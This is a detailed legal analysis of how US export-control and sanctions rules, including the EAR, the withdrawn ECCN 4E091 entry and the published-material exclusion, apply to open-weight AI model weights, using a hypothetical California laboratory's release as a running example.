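# How far export and distribution controls reach open-weight AI model releases

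## What an open-weight release is and how export control works

An open-weight release is the publication of a trained AI model's parameters, or weights, as files that anyone can download, usually at no charge. Export controls are laws by which a government prohibits certain goods, software and know-how from leaving its territory or requires a licence first. In the United States, the main rules for civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Most of these rules are written for transfers with a sender, a recipient and a destination. An open-weight release has a sender, but the recipient can be anyone and the destination can be anywhere with an internet connection. Whether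 the rules cover such a release depends largely on how they define terms such as "export" and "published".

Chinese laboratories now supply most of the leading open-weight models. The National Law Review reported that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens (fragments of text that models read and write) passing through OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen family formed the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a public repository. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the Hugging Face figure also suggests that Chinese models are widely used. The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile moved to restrict foreign access to some models. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department told the American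 developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, a restriction the department later lifted, and that in October China proposed limits on exporting some of its largest models.

### Weights, architecture and code

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplication and addition. Its architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. The weights are the numbers the layers multiply by, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has more than two trillion weights. Training code produces the weights, and a separate, usually much shorter program loads the finished weights and does the arithmetic the architecture calls for.

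A model's weight file is a very long table of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. Someone who has the file and knows the architecture can run the model without the training code or training data, which developers who release weights often withhold. An open-weight release makes the file available, but the licence determines what recipients may do with it. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that open weights do not necessarily come with unrestricted rights to modify or redistribute the model. For example, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, but according to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company.

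### Downloading a model and using it on someone else's server

Most people who use a closed model never receive its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's server runs the model and returns the answer. The provider can refuse a customer or switch the service off. As Sharma observes, people who download an open-weight model can duplicate it, run it on their own machines and keep it forever, and the developer cannot recall it.

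The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long distinguished between sending software to users and letting them run it remotely. In an opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) advised that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider ships nothing to the user, but that transmitting software subject to the EAR is an export. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed an online store whose customers ran applications on the store's servers without downloading anything. BIS concluded that this involves no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, though there may be an export of technology.

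Events in 2026 made the treatment of server access less certain. The June letter to Anthropic covered access to models as well as the models themselves, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. In November BIS issued a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they are bound for a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to the 2009 guidance and finds it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for all of it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* finds similar uncertainty about foreign nationals who use a model hosted in the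 United States.

It is easier to identify an export when a developer releases model weights than when it offers access to a hosted model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that a model answering prompts in real time fits the export categories awkwardly, whereas the regulations already address the release of a file. When a person abroad downloads weights from an American server, the file crosses the border. Open-weight releases raise difficulties under other parts of the rules.

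### The questions in order

In one example, a non-profit laboratory in California trains a model with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. It posts the weights free of charge on a public repository whose servers are in the United States, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the material, including commercially. Regulators use the number of operations as a rough proxy for a model's power, and this run is three times the 10^26 threshold that Shivam reports for the Chinese draft.

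The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* takes an exporter through nearly thirty steps. They start from five facts: what the thing is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The California laboratory knows only the first, because an open release gives it no way to know the other four.

The EAR govern items, meaning commodities, software and technology, along with certain activities such as American help for foreign weapons programmes. Information outside the definition of "technology" is generally not subject to the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The first test for a weight file is therefore whether it fits one of the three categories, and lawyers can argue about which one it fits.

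**Is the item subject to the EAR?** The starting point is every item located in the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, plus some foreign-made items that contain controlled American content or result from American technology. The laboratory's file meets both the location and origin tests. A copy of a Chinese model on an American server would meet the location test.

BIS then excludes several categories from the EAR, including items under another agency's exclusive control, the results of fundamental research, and information and software that are "published". The exclusion for published material is the one that matters for an open-weight release. An exporter considers it at the second of BIS's steps, before looking at any control list, and if it applies, nearly all the later steps no longer do. Americans may still not support the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological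 weapons or missiles, even with material that is outside the EAR.

BIS has jurisdiction over any item subject to the EAR, but that alone does not mean the item needs a licence. Many such items leave the country every day without one.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export occurs when an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) moves from one foreign country to another. A laboratory that uploads its model weights from California to a server in the United States has not exported them. A download in Berlin is an export because it takes a copy out of the country, and if the Berlin user then sends that copy to Nairobi, that is a re-export.

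A deemed export occurs when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats this as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the person look at the material can be enough. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa opens the weight file in the laboratory's office months before the public release. The laboratory has made an export to India if weights are technology or source code, but not if they are object code. This is one reason the classification of weights matters even to laboratories that never publish anything.

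Under the EAR, anyone who posts controlled encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach is exporting it, unless they take adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. The same part of the EAR has no parallel provision for other software. This could mean that posting other software is not in itself an export, or that BIS merely spelled out for encryption what the general definition of an export already covers. The second reading seems likelier to hold for a laboratory that posts files so that people everywhere will download them. The question seldom matters in practice, because software posted for anyone to download is usually already outside the EAR as published material.

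The Commerce Control List sorts items under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). Each entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter looks these up in a chart of countries. An X in the box for the destination means that the export needs a licence. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are classed as EAR99, and the chart sets no licence requirement for them. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule of November 2026 removes 4E091, the entry for model weights.

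EAR99 items face lighter controls but are still restricted. Seven of the EAR's ten general prohibitions apply to every item subject to the EAR, including items not on the control list. They cover embargoed destinations such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, prohibited end uses and end users, and people whom BIS has barred from exporting. Some of these rules depend on what the exporter knows, and BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A laboratory that lets anyone on the internet download a file can hardly doubt that someone in Iran will do so. If the California file stayed subject to the EAR, even an EAR99 classification would therefore leave the laboratory in legal trouble. How the EAR treats published material probably matters more than whether the file is on the control list.

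**Does an exception apply?** The EAR contain conditional licence exceptions that lift a licence requirement for particular kinds of transaction. They generally do not override the seven prohibitions on end uses, end users and embargoed countries. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces a flow chart in which an exporter who needs a licence and finds no exception can only apply for the licence. A laboratory could apply to send its model to a named university in Brazil, but it is hard to see how it could apply to send it to everyone, so requiring a licence for an open-weight release would come close to banning it.

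### Export without payment

The California laboratory's release can be an export even though nobody pays for it. Section 734.13 of the EAR defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes sending or taking an item out "in any manner". The definition doesn't require a buyer, price or contract. An engineer who carries a controlled file abroad on a laptop exports it, and so does one who emails it to a friend abroad as a favour. The definitions of re-export and deemed export don't require a sale either. The drafters did mention ownership once, in a clause on the transfer of spacecraft, so they could write a test of that kind when they wanted one.

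The EAR use benefit to identify the parties to an export. In the 2009 opinion, BIS quotes the definition of a principal party in interest as whoever receives the "primary benefit, monetary or otherwise" of the transaction. A laboratory that gives its model away for reputation or out of conviction could meet that definition.

Releasing the weights for free does not affect whether the laboratory has exported them, and it is not what makes them published. Material can count as published even if the public has to buy it, so long as anyone may buy it and there are no restrictions on passing it on. The Apache licence may help the weights count as published, because it leaves recipients free to redistribute them.

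### Sanctions and product rules

Two other bodies of law can apply to the same release. Sanctions come mainly from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), for the most part under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). They restrict dealings with particular people and countries, and they can cover services as well as things. Remote use of a model can therefore violate sanctions even when BIS's export rules don't restrict it. If the laboratory also ran its model on a public website and a user in Iran typed in a question, then on the reasoning of the 2014 opinion no software would have left the United States. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that the provider in such a case would still be exporting a service to Iran, in violation of OFAC's rules.

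The US government can also sanction a foreign developer. Sharma reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Treasury Secretary described sanctions as "on the table", and the administration was weighing whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List. BIS maintains that list under the EAR. The list restricts what others may send to a listed company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself stop an American from downloading its weights.

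Unlike export controls, which apply to what leaves a territory, rules on placing products on a market apply to what enters it, regardless of who made it or where it originated. They typically impose safety, documentation or labelling duties on the supplier. The main example for AI models is European Union product law, under which a supplier's duties depend partly on whether it acts in the course of a "commercial activity", meaning supply in a business-related context, whether or not the user pays. The California laboratory could be free to let its file leave the United States and still have obligations to European regulators once people in Europe can download it.

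## Whether model weights are a commodity, software or technology

A file of model weights does not fit neatly into any of the EAR's definitions of commodity, software and technology, which were not written with such files in mind. Lawyers who have considered the question tend to classify weights as technology. That is probably the best reading, but it depends on identifying an item that the weights are necessary for, which is difficult.

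### The definitions

ECRA, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2020), names the same three kinds of item but defines only technology, which "includes" information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Congress left the meaning of "commodity" and "software" to the agency, which supplied it in part 772 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*:

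- A commodity is "any article, material, or supply except technology and software".
- Software is a collection of programs or microprograms "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that converts into one.
- Technology is information "necessary for" the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item.

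The regulation's definition of technology uses "means" where the statute's uses "includes". BIS could perhaps adopt a wider definition under the statute, but for now an exporter can rely on the regulation's narrower one.

Commodity is the easiest category to rule out for model weights. It covers any article, material or supply that is not software or technology, so a file does not qualify merely because it is neither of those. Part 772 describes a material as crude or processed matter, and the numbers stored on a hard drive are not obviously an article of any kind, even though the drive itself is a commodity. BIS also treats information that falls outside "technology" as generally outside the EAR, which would make little sense if such information became a commodity by default.

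The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can override the usual classification by rule, as it has for encryption software. According to a control-list note reprinted in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value, and so treats it like a commodity for licensing. One could make the same case for weights, which people want for their function rather than the information they convey. BIS did not make that argument when it listed weights in the 2025 rule.

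### Whether a weight file is a sequence of instructions

In the format most developers now use, a weight file has a short header, which gives the name, shape and number format of each table, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions; those are in the separate program that runs the model. On this view, weights are data, like the price list a shop's till uses.

The argument for calling weights software is that they function as instructions. Much the same program runs different models, and swapping the weights may change its task from translating French to writing computer code. In this sense the program acts like an interpreter for the weights. Another program also has to read a Python script, and nobody doubts that the script is software. Part 772 slightly supports this argument because it includes instructions "convertible into" executable form, and developers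 can package weights and the code that runs them as one executable file.

Changing a program's behaviour is not enough to make something software, since a table of tax rates can do that too. A Python script determines which operation comes next, but weights mostly do not. They supply the quantities for operations whose order the architecture fixes. The distinction is less clear in some models, where the weights also influence which blocks of the network handle a given word.

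File formats complicate the question of whether weights are software. An older format that many developers used with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, stores the numbers with a small set of instructions for rebuilding them in memory, so the file contains a program. But the format probably shouldn't decide the classification, because a laboratory could then take the same weights out of the software category by saving them in a newer format that omits the instructions.

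In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as "software programs" and weights as "numerical parameters" that training adjusts, which suggests that the weights are one part of a larger piece of software. The weights together with the code that runs them are software on almost any reading. A laboratory that posts both has certainly released some software, even if the weights alone don't count as software.

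### Source code and object code

If a court did accept that weights are software, it might then have to decide whether they are source code or object code. Part 772 defines source code, the form programmers write and read, as "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into executable form. Object code is the executable form that machines run, produced by compiling source code.

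Weights resemble object code in that people cannot read them, and two trillion numbers are not the "convenient expression" that the definition of source code requires. But no compiler produced them, and the training code is not their source code as defined, since the same training code yields different weights when the data differ. Weights are closer to source code in how they are modified, because developers usually change a model by training its weights further, much as programmers change a program by editing its source. A court that took the two definitions literally could conclude that weights are neither source code nor object code.

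### Information, and the item it is necessary for

Weights are information in the ordinary sense, and technology can take any form. A note to the definition gives examples, including blueprints, diagrams, "models", formulae and tables. The neighbouring words suggest that the drafters used "models" to mean scale models or mathematical descriptions of a product. The law firm Mayer Brown points out, in an analysis carried by Mondaq, that the word dates at least to 1996, although neural networks already existed then. The note also lists only the forms that technology may take, so a model or a table of numbers must still be information necessary for something.

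To count as technology, the weights must be necessary for an activity such as developing or operating an item, and the complete model is the most natural candidate for that item. If the model as a whole is software, the weights are necessary for operating it, because without them the code produces noise. They are less clearly necessary for developing it, since a developer needs training code, data and a good deal of know-how, and the weights are the result. The regulation lists "operation" separately, so being necessary for operation is enough. The statute lists only "development, production, or use", but running a model is a use of it in any normal sense.

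It is somewhat artificial to separate a model's weights from its code and call the weights information about the code. By the same reasoning, the word list inside a spell-checker is technology for operating the spell-checker. The result sounds strange but does limited harm, because technology not named on the control list is classified as EAR99 and faces only the lighter controls.

People also use weights to develop other models. Suppose someone in Berlin fine-tunes the California laboratory's model, training it further on new examples. Under another note in part 772, a redesigned item is a new one, and information about the new design counts as technology for developing or producing it. The original weights are clearly necessary for developing the derivative. Since adapting models is one of the main reasons people download weights, this may be the better argument for classifying openly released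 weights as technology, although it too assumes that a model is software.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a model's answer might itself be technology if it is information necessary for developing a controlled item, such as software for carrying out cyberattacks. Extending this reasoning to the weights would make the file technology for any controlled item the model can help someone build. That seems a stretch, because the file holds the means of generating an attack on request, not a working attack that the recipient can look up. A lathe, similarly, is not technology for the parts it turns. It is also hard to call the information "necessary" when another model or a textbook would do as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about one of the two Anthropic models in the June letter, adds that the answers do not exist until someone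 asks for them, and that BIS has declined to treat merely potential access to technology as a release of it.

Rozenshtein is more direct about the weights themselves, calling them "the actual technology item itself". The Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Neither identifies the item that the weights are necessary for. Mayer Brown observes that the government's June letter to Anthropic also doesn't identify any item for which the company's models are necessary or required. The firm adds that, if the letter controls the models themselves, Commerce has for the first time treated an AI model, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

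### "Necessary" and "required"

Mayer Brown also contrasts the statute's "necessary" with the EAR's "required". The two terms do differ, but the EAR's own definition of technology, in part 772, also uses "necessary". "Required" matters later, when an entry on the control list covers technology required for a listed product. It is narrower than "necessary" because it covers only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels".

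Part 772 illustrates the term "required" with a product that BIS controls if it operates at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using technologies A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz. Only D and E count as "required", even though the manufacturer also needs A, B and C.

Weights would probably meet this stricter test if the list controlled models by performance. Two laboratories might use the same published architecture and nearly the same code to run their models, and only one of the models might cross the performance threshold. The weights would account for the difference. BIS reasoned similarly in 2025, when it called weights valuable because others can often look up or reverse-engineer the architecture and supporting code more easily than they can train new weights. But "required" is defined in relation to a controlled product, so the test cannot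 be applied without one.

BIS has classified model weights only once, as technology. It listed them under entry 4E091, in the technology group (group E) of the control list, and also called them technology in the accompanying licence conditions. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry did not necessarily cover the architecture or ancillary code, and the rule waived the licence for some deemed exports of weights. BIS would have had no reason to write that waiver if it had considered weights object code. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule removing the entry took effect on 19 November 2026. The classification therefore no longer binds anyone, but it remains the best evidence of how BIS would classify weights if it listed them again.

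### What depends on the answer

When someone abroad downloads the California laboratory's file, the download is an export whichever category the file falls into. The category matters more inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers technology and source code but not object code. It also affects whether the exclusion for published material can apply, since that exclusion covers information and software but not commodities.

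| If the weights are | Giving a copy to a foreign employee in California is an export | The exclusion for published material is available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A commodity | No | No |
| Source code | Yes | Yes |
| Object code, or software of neither kind | No | Yes |
| Technology | Yes | Yes |
| None of these | No, the EAR do not apply | Not needed |

The choice between software and technology changes little for the open release, but it can matter a great deal in the months before. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would barely affect ordinary users of a hosted model. It would apply to the developer's staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worried the government.

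Object code seems to be left out because it lets people use a program without showing them how it works. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the process is hard and inefficient, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that this possibility has not led BIS to treat object code like source code. The same reasoning favours treating weights as object code, since they let the holder run the model but reveal almost nothing about how to build it. However, the holder can also modify the model, which is much harder to do with ordinary object code.

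It is also unclear what counts as releasing weights to a person. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because the viewing must reveal the technology. An engineer from India who scrolls through a few thousand of the laboratory's weights learns nothing from them. If she copies the whole file to a machine she controls, the argument that a release has occurred is much stronger.

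### Stolen code and downloaded software in the courts

Courts have had to decide whether intangible files are goods, mostly in prosecutions under the National Stolen Property Act, a US statute that makes it a crime to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" across state lines. The starting point is *Dowling v. United States* (1985), in which the Supreme Court considered a man who had shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records. He had infringed the copyright in the songs but had not stolen the records, and the Court held that the statute did not cover his shipments. It reasoned that an infringer does not take physical control of a copyright or wholly deprive its owner of its use, and that the statute seemed to require the thing transported to be the same thing someone had physically taken.

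Lower courts applied this to computer code. In *United States v. Brown* (1991), the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of charges against a man accused of taking source code from his former employer. It reasoned that a computer program is intangible intellectual property and cannot by itself be stolen goods. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit reversed the conviction of a programmer who, as he was leaving Goldman Sachs, had uploaded source code from the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. He had taken nothing physical, and the bank still had its code. In *United States v. Agrawal* (2013), the same court upheld the conviction of a man who had printed a bank's trading code and carried it home, because the paper was a good.

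The export statute covers software and technology as well as commodities, includes information in intangible form, and treats a "transmission" out of the country as an export. The distinction these cases draw between electronic and printed copies therefore does not carry over to a laboratory emailing its weights abroad. Aleynikov's upload to Germany was not a transport of stolen goods, but sending a file from New York to a German server is plainly an export if the file is subject to the EAR. The stolen-property statute concerns whether someone has taken a thing from its owner, while export controls concern where the thing goes, regardless of whether the sender keeps a copy.

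Aleynikov's later prosecution shows how much the wording of a statute matters. New York prosecuted him for the same upload under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. In 2018 the state's highest court upheld his conviction because the copy on the German server took up physical space on a drive.

The Court of Justice of the European Union came closest to calling a file alone a good in *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (C-410/19, 2021). An agent who had promoted a company's software wanted compensation when the company ended the contract. The EU directive on commercial agents protects only those who deal in the "sale of goods", and customers downloaded this software. The Court held that goods are products that have a monetary value and can be the subject of commercial transactions, whether they arrive on a disc or over a network. Supplying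 a download for a fee, with a perpetual licence, was therefore a sale of goods.

That reading served a directive meant to protect agents, and the test required a fee. The California laboratory's Apache licence is perpetual but free, so its release would not be a sale under this ruling even if the file is a good. Courts interpreting other laws have also reached different results. The US Supreme Court in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) treated drivers' personal data as a thing in interstate commerce, while the Fifth Circuit in *Van Loon* (2024) held that certain self-executing computer code was not property that the Treasury could block.

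The American theft cases may be of limited help in an export dispute. ECRA does not define "commodity", and a court looking for the word's ordinary meaning could find some support in *Brown* and *Aleynikov* for the view that a file without a physical carrier is not a commodity. Commodities cannot qualify for the exclusion for published material, so a laboratory would have reason to cite these cases if BIS tried to treat weights as it treats encryption software.

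## Whether existing control lists cover model weights

No entry on the US control list names model weights today. One did between January 2025 and November 2026, but the government stopped enforcing it before exporters had to comply, and it never applied to openly released weights. The remaining entries cover items such as hacking tools, pathogens and weapons. They might cover a model built for use in one of those areas, but probably not a general-purpose model.

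### What ECCN 4E091 controlled

BIS created ECCN 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), published five days before President Biden left office. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the entry as the first export control on model weights. The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations and required a licence to send them to any country.

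The Bureau of Industry and Security used a single layer of N weights to illustrate how to count training operations. Running one piece of training data forward through the layer takes 2N operations, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND. If the same formula holds for a whole model, training a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations, the same number as the California laboratory's run. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

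Developers often train one model on text written by another, which could have let them keep the official count of training operations low. BIS therefore required a developer to add the operations spent generating the data if more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. For example, suppose a company used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a closed model, mostly on the unpublished output of another closed model that had taken 5 × 10^25 to train. The total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the new model would need a licence. If the data came from an open-weight model instead, the company would add only the operations spent generating it.

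BIS planned to presume approval of licence applications for 18 places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and presume denial everywhere else. Under a licence exception, companies headquartered in those places or in the United States could receive weights without a licence in most of the world if they met security requirements, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an API.

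The entry also had its own foreign direct product rule, which extended US control to weights trained outside the United States. BIS treated a foreign data centre as a plant and its advanced chips as major components of the plant. If the chips were subject to the EAR, as most advanced chips were, any weights above the threshold produced in the data centre were also subject to it. A French company could therefore have needed a US licence to send its own closed model from Paris to São Paulo.

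### The exemptions

Note 1 to the entry exempted "published" weights, which broadly means weights available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. The California laboratory would therefore have needed no licence to release its weights openly, although it might have needed one to email them to a colleague in Brazil before the release.

BIS gave several reasons for exempting open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best of them to be weaker than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of publication to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks "for now". These reasons suggest that BIS saw the exemption as a policy choice it could revisit. But Note 1 presents the exemption as a consequence of section 734.7, the general provision on published material. If that is right, BIS could not have controlled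 published weights just by omitting the note.

Note 2 tied the control on closed models to the best published model, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if an equally good one was free to download. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if its training took at least that many operations and at least 10^26.

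Suppose the California laboratory's model becomes the most capable published model, and no published method could match it with fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations. M is then 3 × 10^26. A rival's closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations no longer needs the licence it needed the day before the release, but a closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 still needs one. If a published method could already achieve the same capability with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, M would be 1.5 × 10^26 and the rival would still need its licence. Under the note, later algorithmic progress should not lower M.

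The entry also exempted models derived from published ones, up to a limit on the additional training. The regulatory text in the Federal Register, which binds exporters, sets this limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations "defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. The reference to Note 2 most naturally means 25% of M, not 25% of the operations used to train the model being adapted. Some summaries of the rule instead give 10^25 operations or 10%, and BIS's preamble to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.

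| Operations needed to match the best published model (M) | Closed models need a licence from | Extra training allowed on a published model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

On the middle row's figures, if a company in Berlin adapts the California model using another 5 × 10^25 operations and keeps the result private, the total is 3.5 × 10^26. That is above the threshold, but the new weights are exempt because the addition is within the limit. If the company uses 9 × 10^25 operations instead, the addition exceeds the limit and the weights are not exempt, though the company could still avoid the licence requirement by publishing them.

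The threshold moved no matter who published the best open model, so a release by a Chinese company could have freed American companies to export their closed models. BIS described the note as an exemption for models less powerful than the best open one, but the note compared models by number of operations. BIS also observed that closed developers had private methods that got more capability out of the same computation. A developer with such methods could have used fewer than M operations to build a model better than any published one, and exported it without a licence.

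### From non-enforcement to removal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

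Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to disapprove it. According to Pillsbury, the GAO found in May 2026 that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the Act and that BIS had not sent it to Congress. The planned rescission was not yet open to review because Commerce had not taken the formal steps to carry it out.

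The GAO cannot order an agency to enforce anything, so the finding changed little in practice, but it confirmed that exporters were relying on a promise of non-enforcement and not on a change in the law. A company that sent a large closed model abroad without a licence during those eighteen months may still have broken the rule. Laboratories that published their weights faced much less legal risk, because the entry exempted published weights whether or not anyone enforced it.

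BIS took several attempts to remove the entry. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the bureau sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. An earlier regulatory agenda had said the rule would rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule. BIS then planned a formal rescission by the end of fiscal year 2026 in September, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), but missed that date.

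An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 finally deleted 4E091 and, as Holland & Knight note, the foreign direct product rule for weights. Some of the Diffusion Rule survives. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope of a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for chip manufacturing. BIS is taking comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

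The removal does not show that BIS concluded, after consideration, that weights are safe to export. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as a measure on remote access to chips and does not mention model weights. The bureau also used a letter rather than a list entry to restrict Anthropic's models in June, and it can do so again.

Now that the entry is gone, the weights of even the largest closed model are EAR99 unless another entry covers them. A model's size no longer triggers an export licence requirement under the control list.

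### What "specially designed" demands

Most of the control list entries that might still apply to model weights cover software "specially designed" for some purpose or technology "required" for a listed product. Technology is "required" if it is peculiarly responsible for the product's controlled performance.

Part 772 of the EAR defines "specially designed" in two stages. The first covers software if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the functions described in the control list entry, or if it is for use in or with a listed commodity. The second excludes some of that software, including software developed as a general-purpose product with no knowledge that it was for a particular commodity or type of commodity. It also excludes software developed for use with both controlled and uncontrolled products. A developer who relies on either exclusion needs supporting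 documents from the time of development.

A general-purpose language model seems a good candidate for release under the definition. Its developer trains it to answer questions, write code and summarise documents for any user, and could easily find product plans and marketing drafts that say so. The definition is less helpful to a developer who has deliberately trained the model on a controlled task. If a laboratory spends months teaching a general model to break into computers, it can less easily call that skill a by-product, even if most customers use the model for email.

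All this assumes that weights are software. If they are technology, the "required" test usually applies instead.

### Intrusion software

The entries on hacking tools probably come closest to covering some current models. The EAR define "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures, and that also either extracts or modifies data or changes how a program runs so that outside instructions can execute. ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software, and 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. The list does not control intrusion software itself.

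A model that writes working exploits does literally generate intrusion software, but it is harder to argue that a general-purpose model is "specially designed" to do so, in the wording of 4D004. Such a model writes exploits because it can write code, and the same ability lets it write a payroll system. The drafters of 4D004 were thinking of the products that surveillance companies sell to governments, which let an operator build an infected file, send it to a target and control the target's phone from a console.

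The words "or modified" could matter more for open-weight models. Suppose someone fine-tunes the California laboratory's model on thousands of examples of malware that evades detection, then packages the result with the code that runs it. That package looks like software modified for generating intrusion software. Someone else's fine-tuning would not make the original model controlled.

The wording of the technology entry, 4E001.c, could favour the government. The two paragraphs before it cover technology "according to the General Technology Note", which brings in the "required" test. Paragraph c omits that phrase and covers technology for the development of intrusion software. The government could therefore argue that weights need only be "necessary" for that development, the lower standard in the general definition of technology. However, people wrote intrusion software long before language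 models could, so it is hard to call any one model necessary. Sharing information for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response is also exempt.

If one of these entries did apply, a licence exception would not cover an open release. The exception for cybersecurity items can cover 4E001.c technology, but not exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba, which an open release also reaches.

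### Controlled pathogens

ECCN 1C351 lists dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, including Ebola virus and ricin, and 1E001 covers technology required for developing or producing them. The "required" test is awkward to apply here because a virus has no performance level to exceed. The nearest equivalent is information that determines whether someone ends up with the listed organism.

A general-purpose model contains a good deal of microbiology, some of which would help a person grow a listed agent. But much of that knowledge is also in textbooks, so the weights are hardly peculiarly responsible for the result. The argument that the weights are covered is stronger if the model can supply something the literature lacks, such as a correction to a failed experiment or the sequence of a new variant.

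Specialised biological models raise a more serious question. If a model trained on viral genomes can produce complete sequences that yield a working copy of a listed virus, its weights contribute something specific to producing that virus, although the user still needs equipment, materials and skill. An exporter would also have to consider 2D352, which covers software that is designed for certain DNA synthesis machines and can design and build functional genetic elements. A model that only outputs sequences is probably not "designed for" such a machine, but a product that connects the model to the machine might be.

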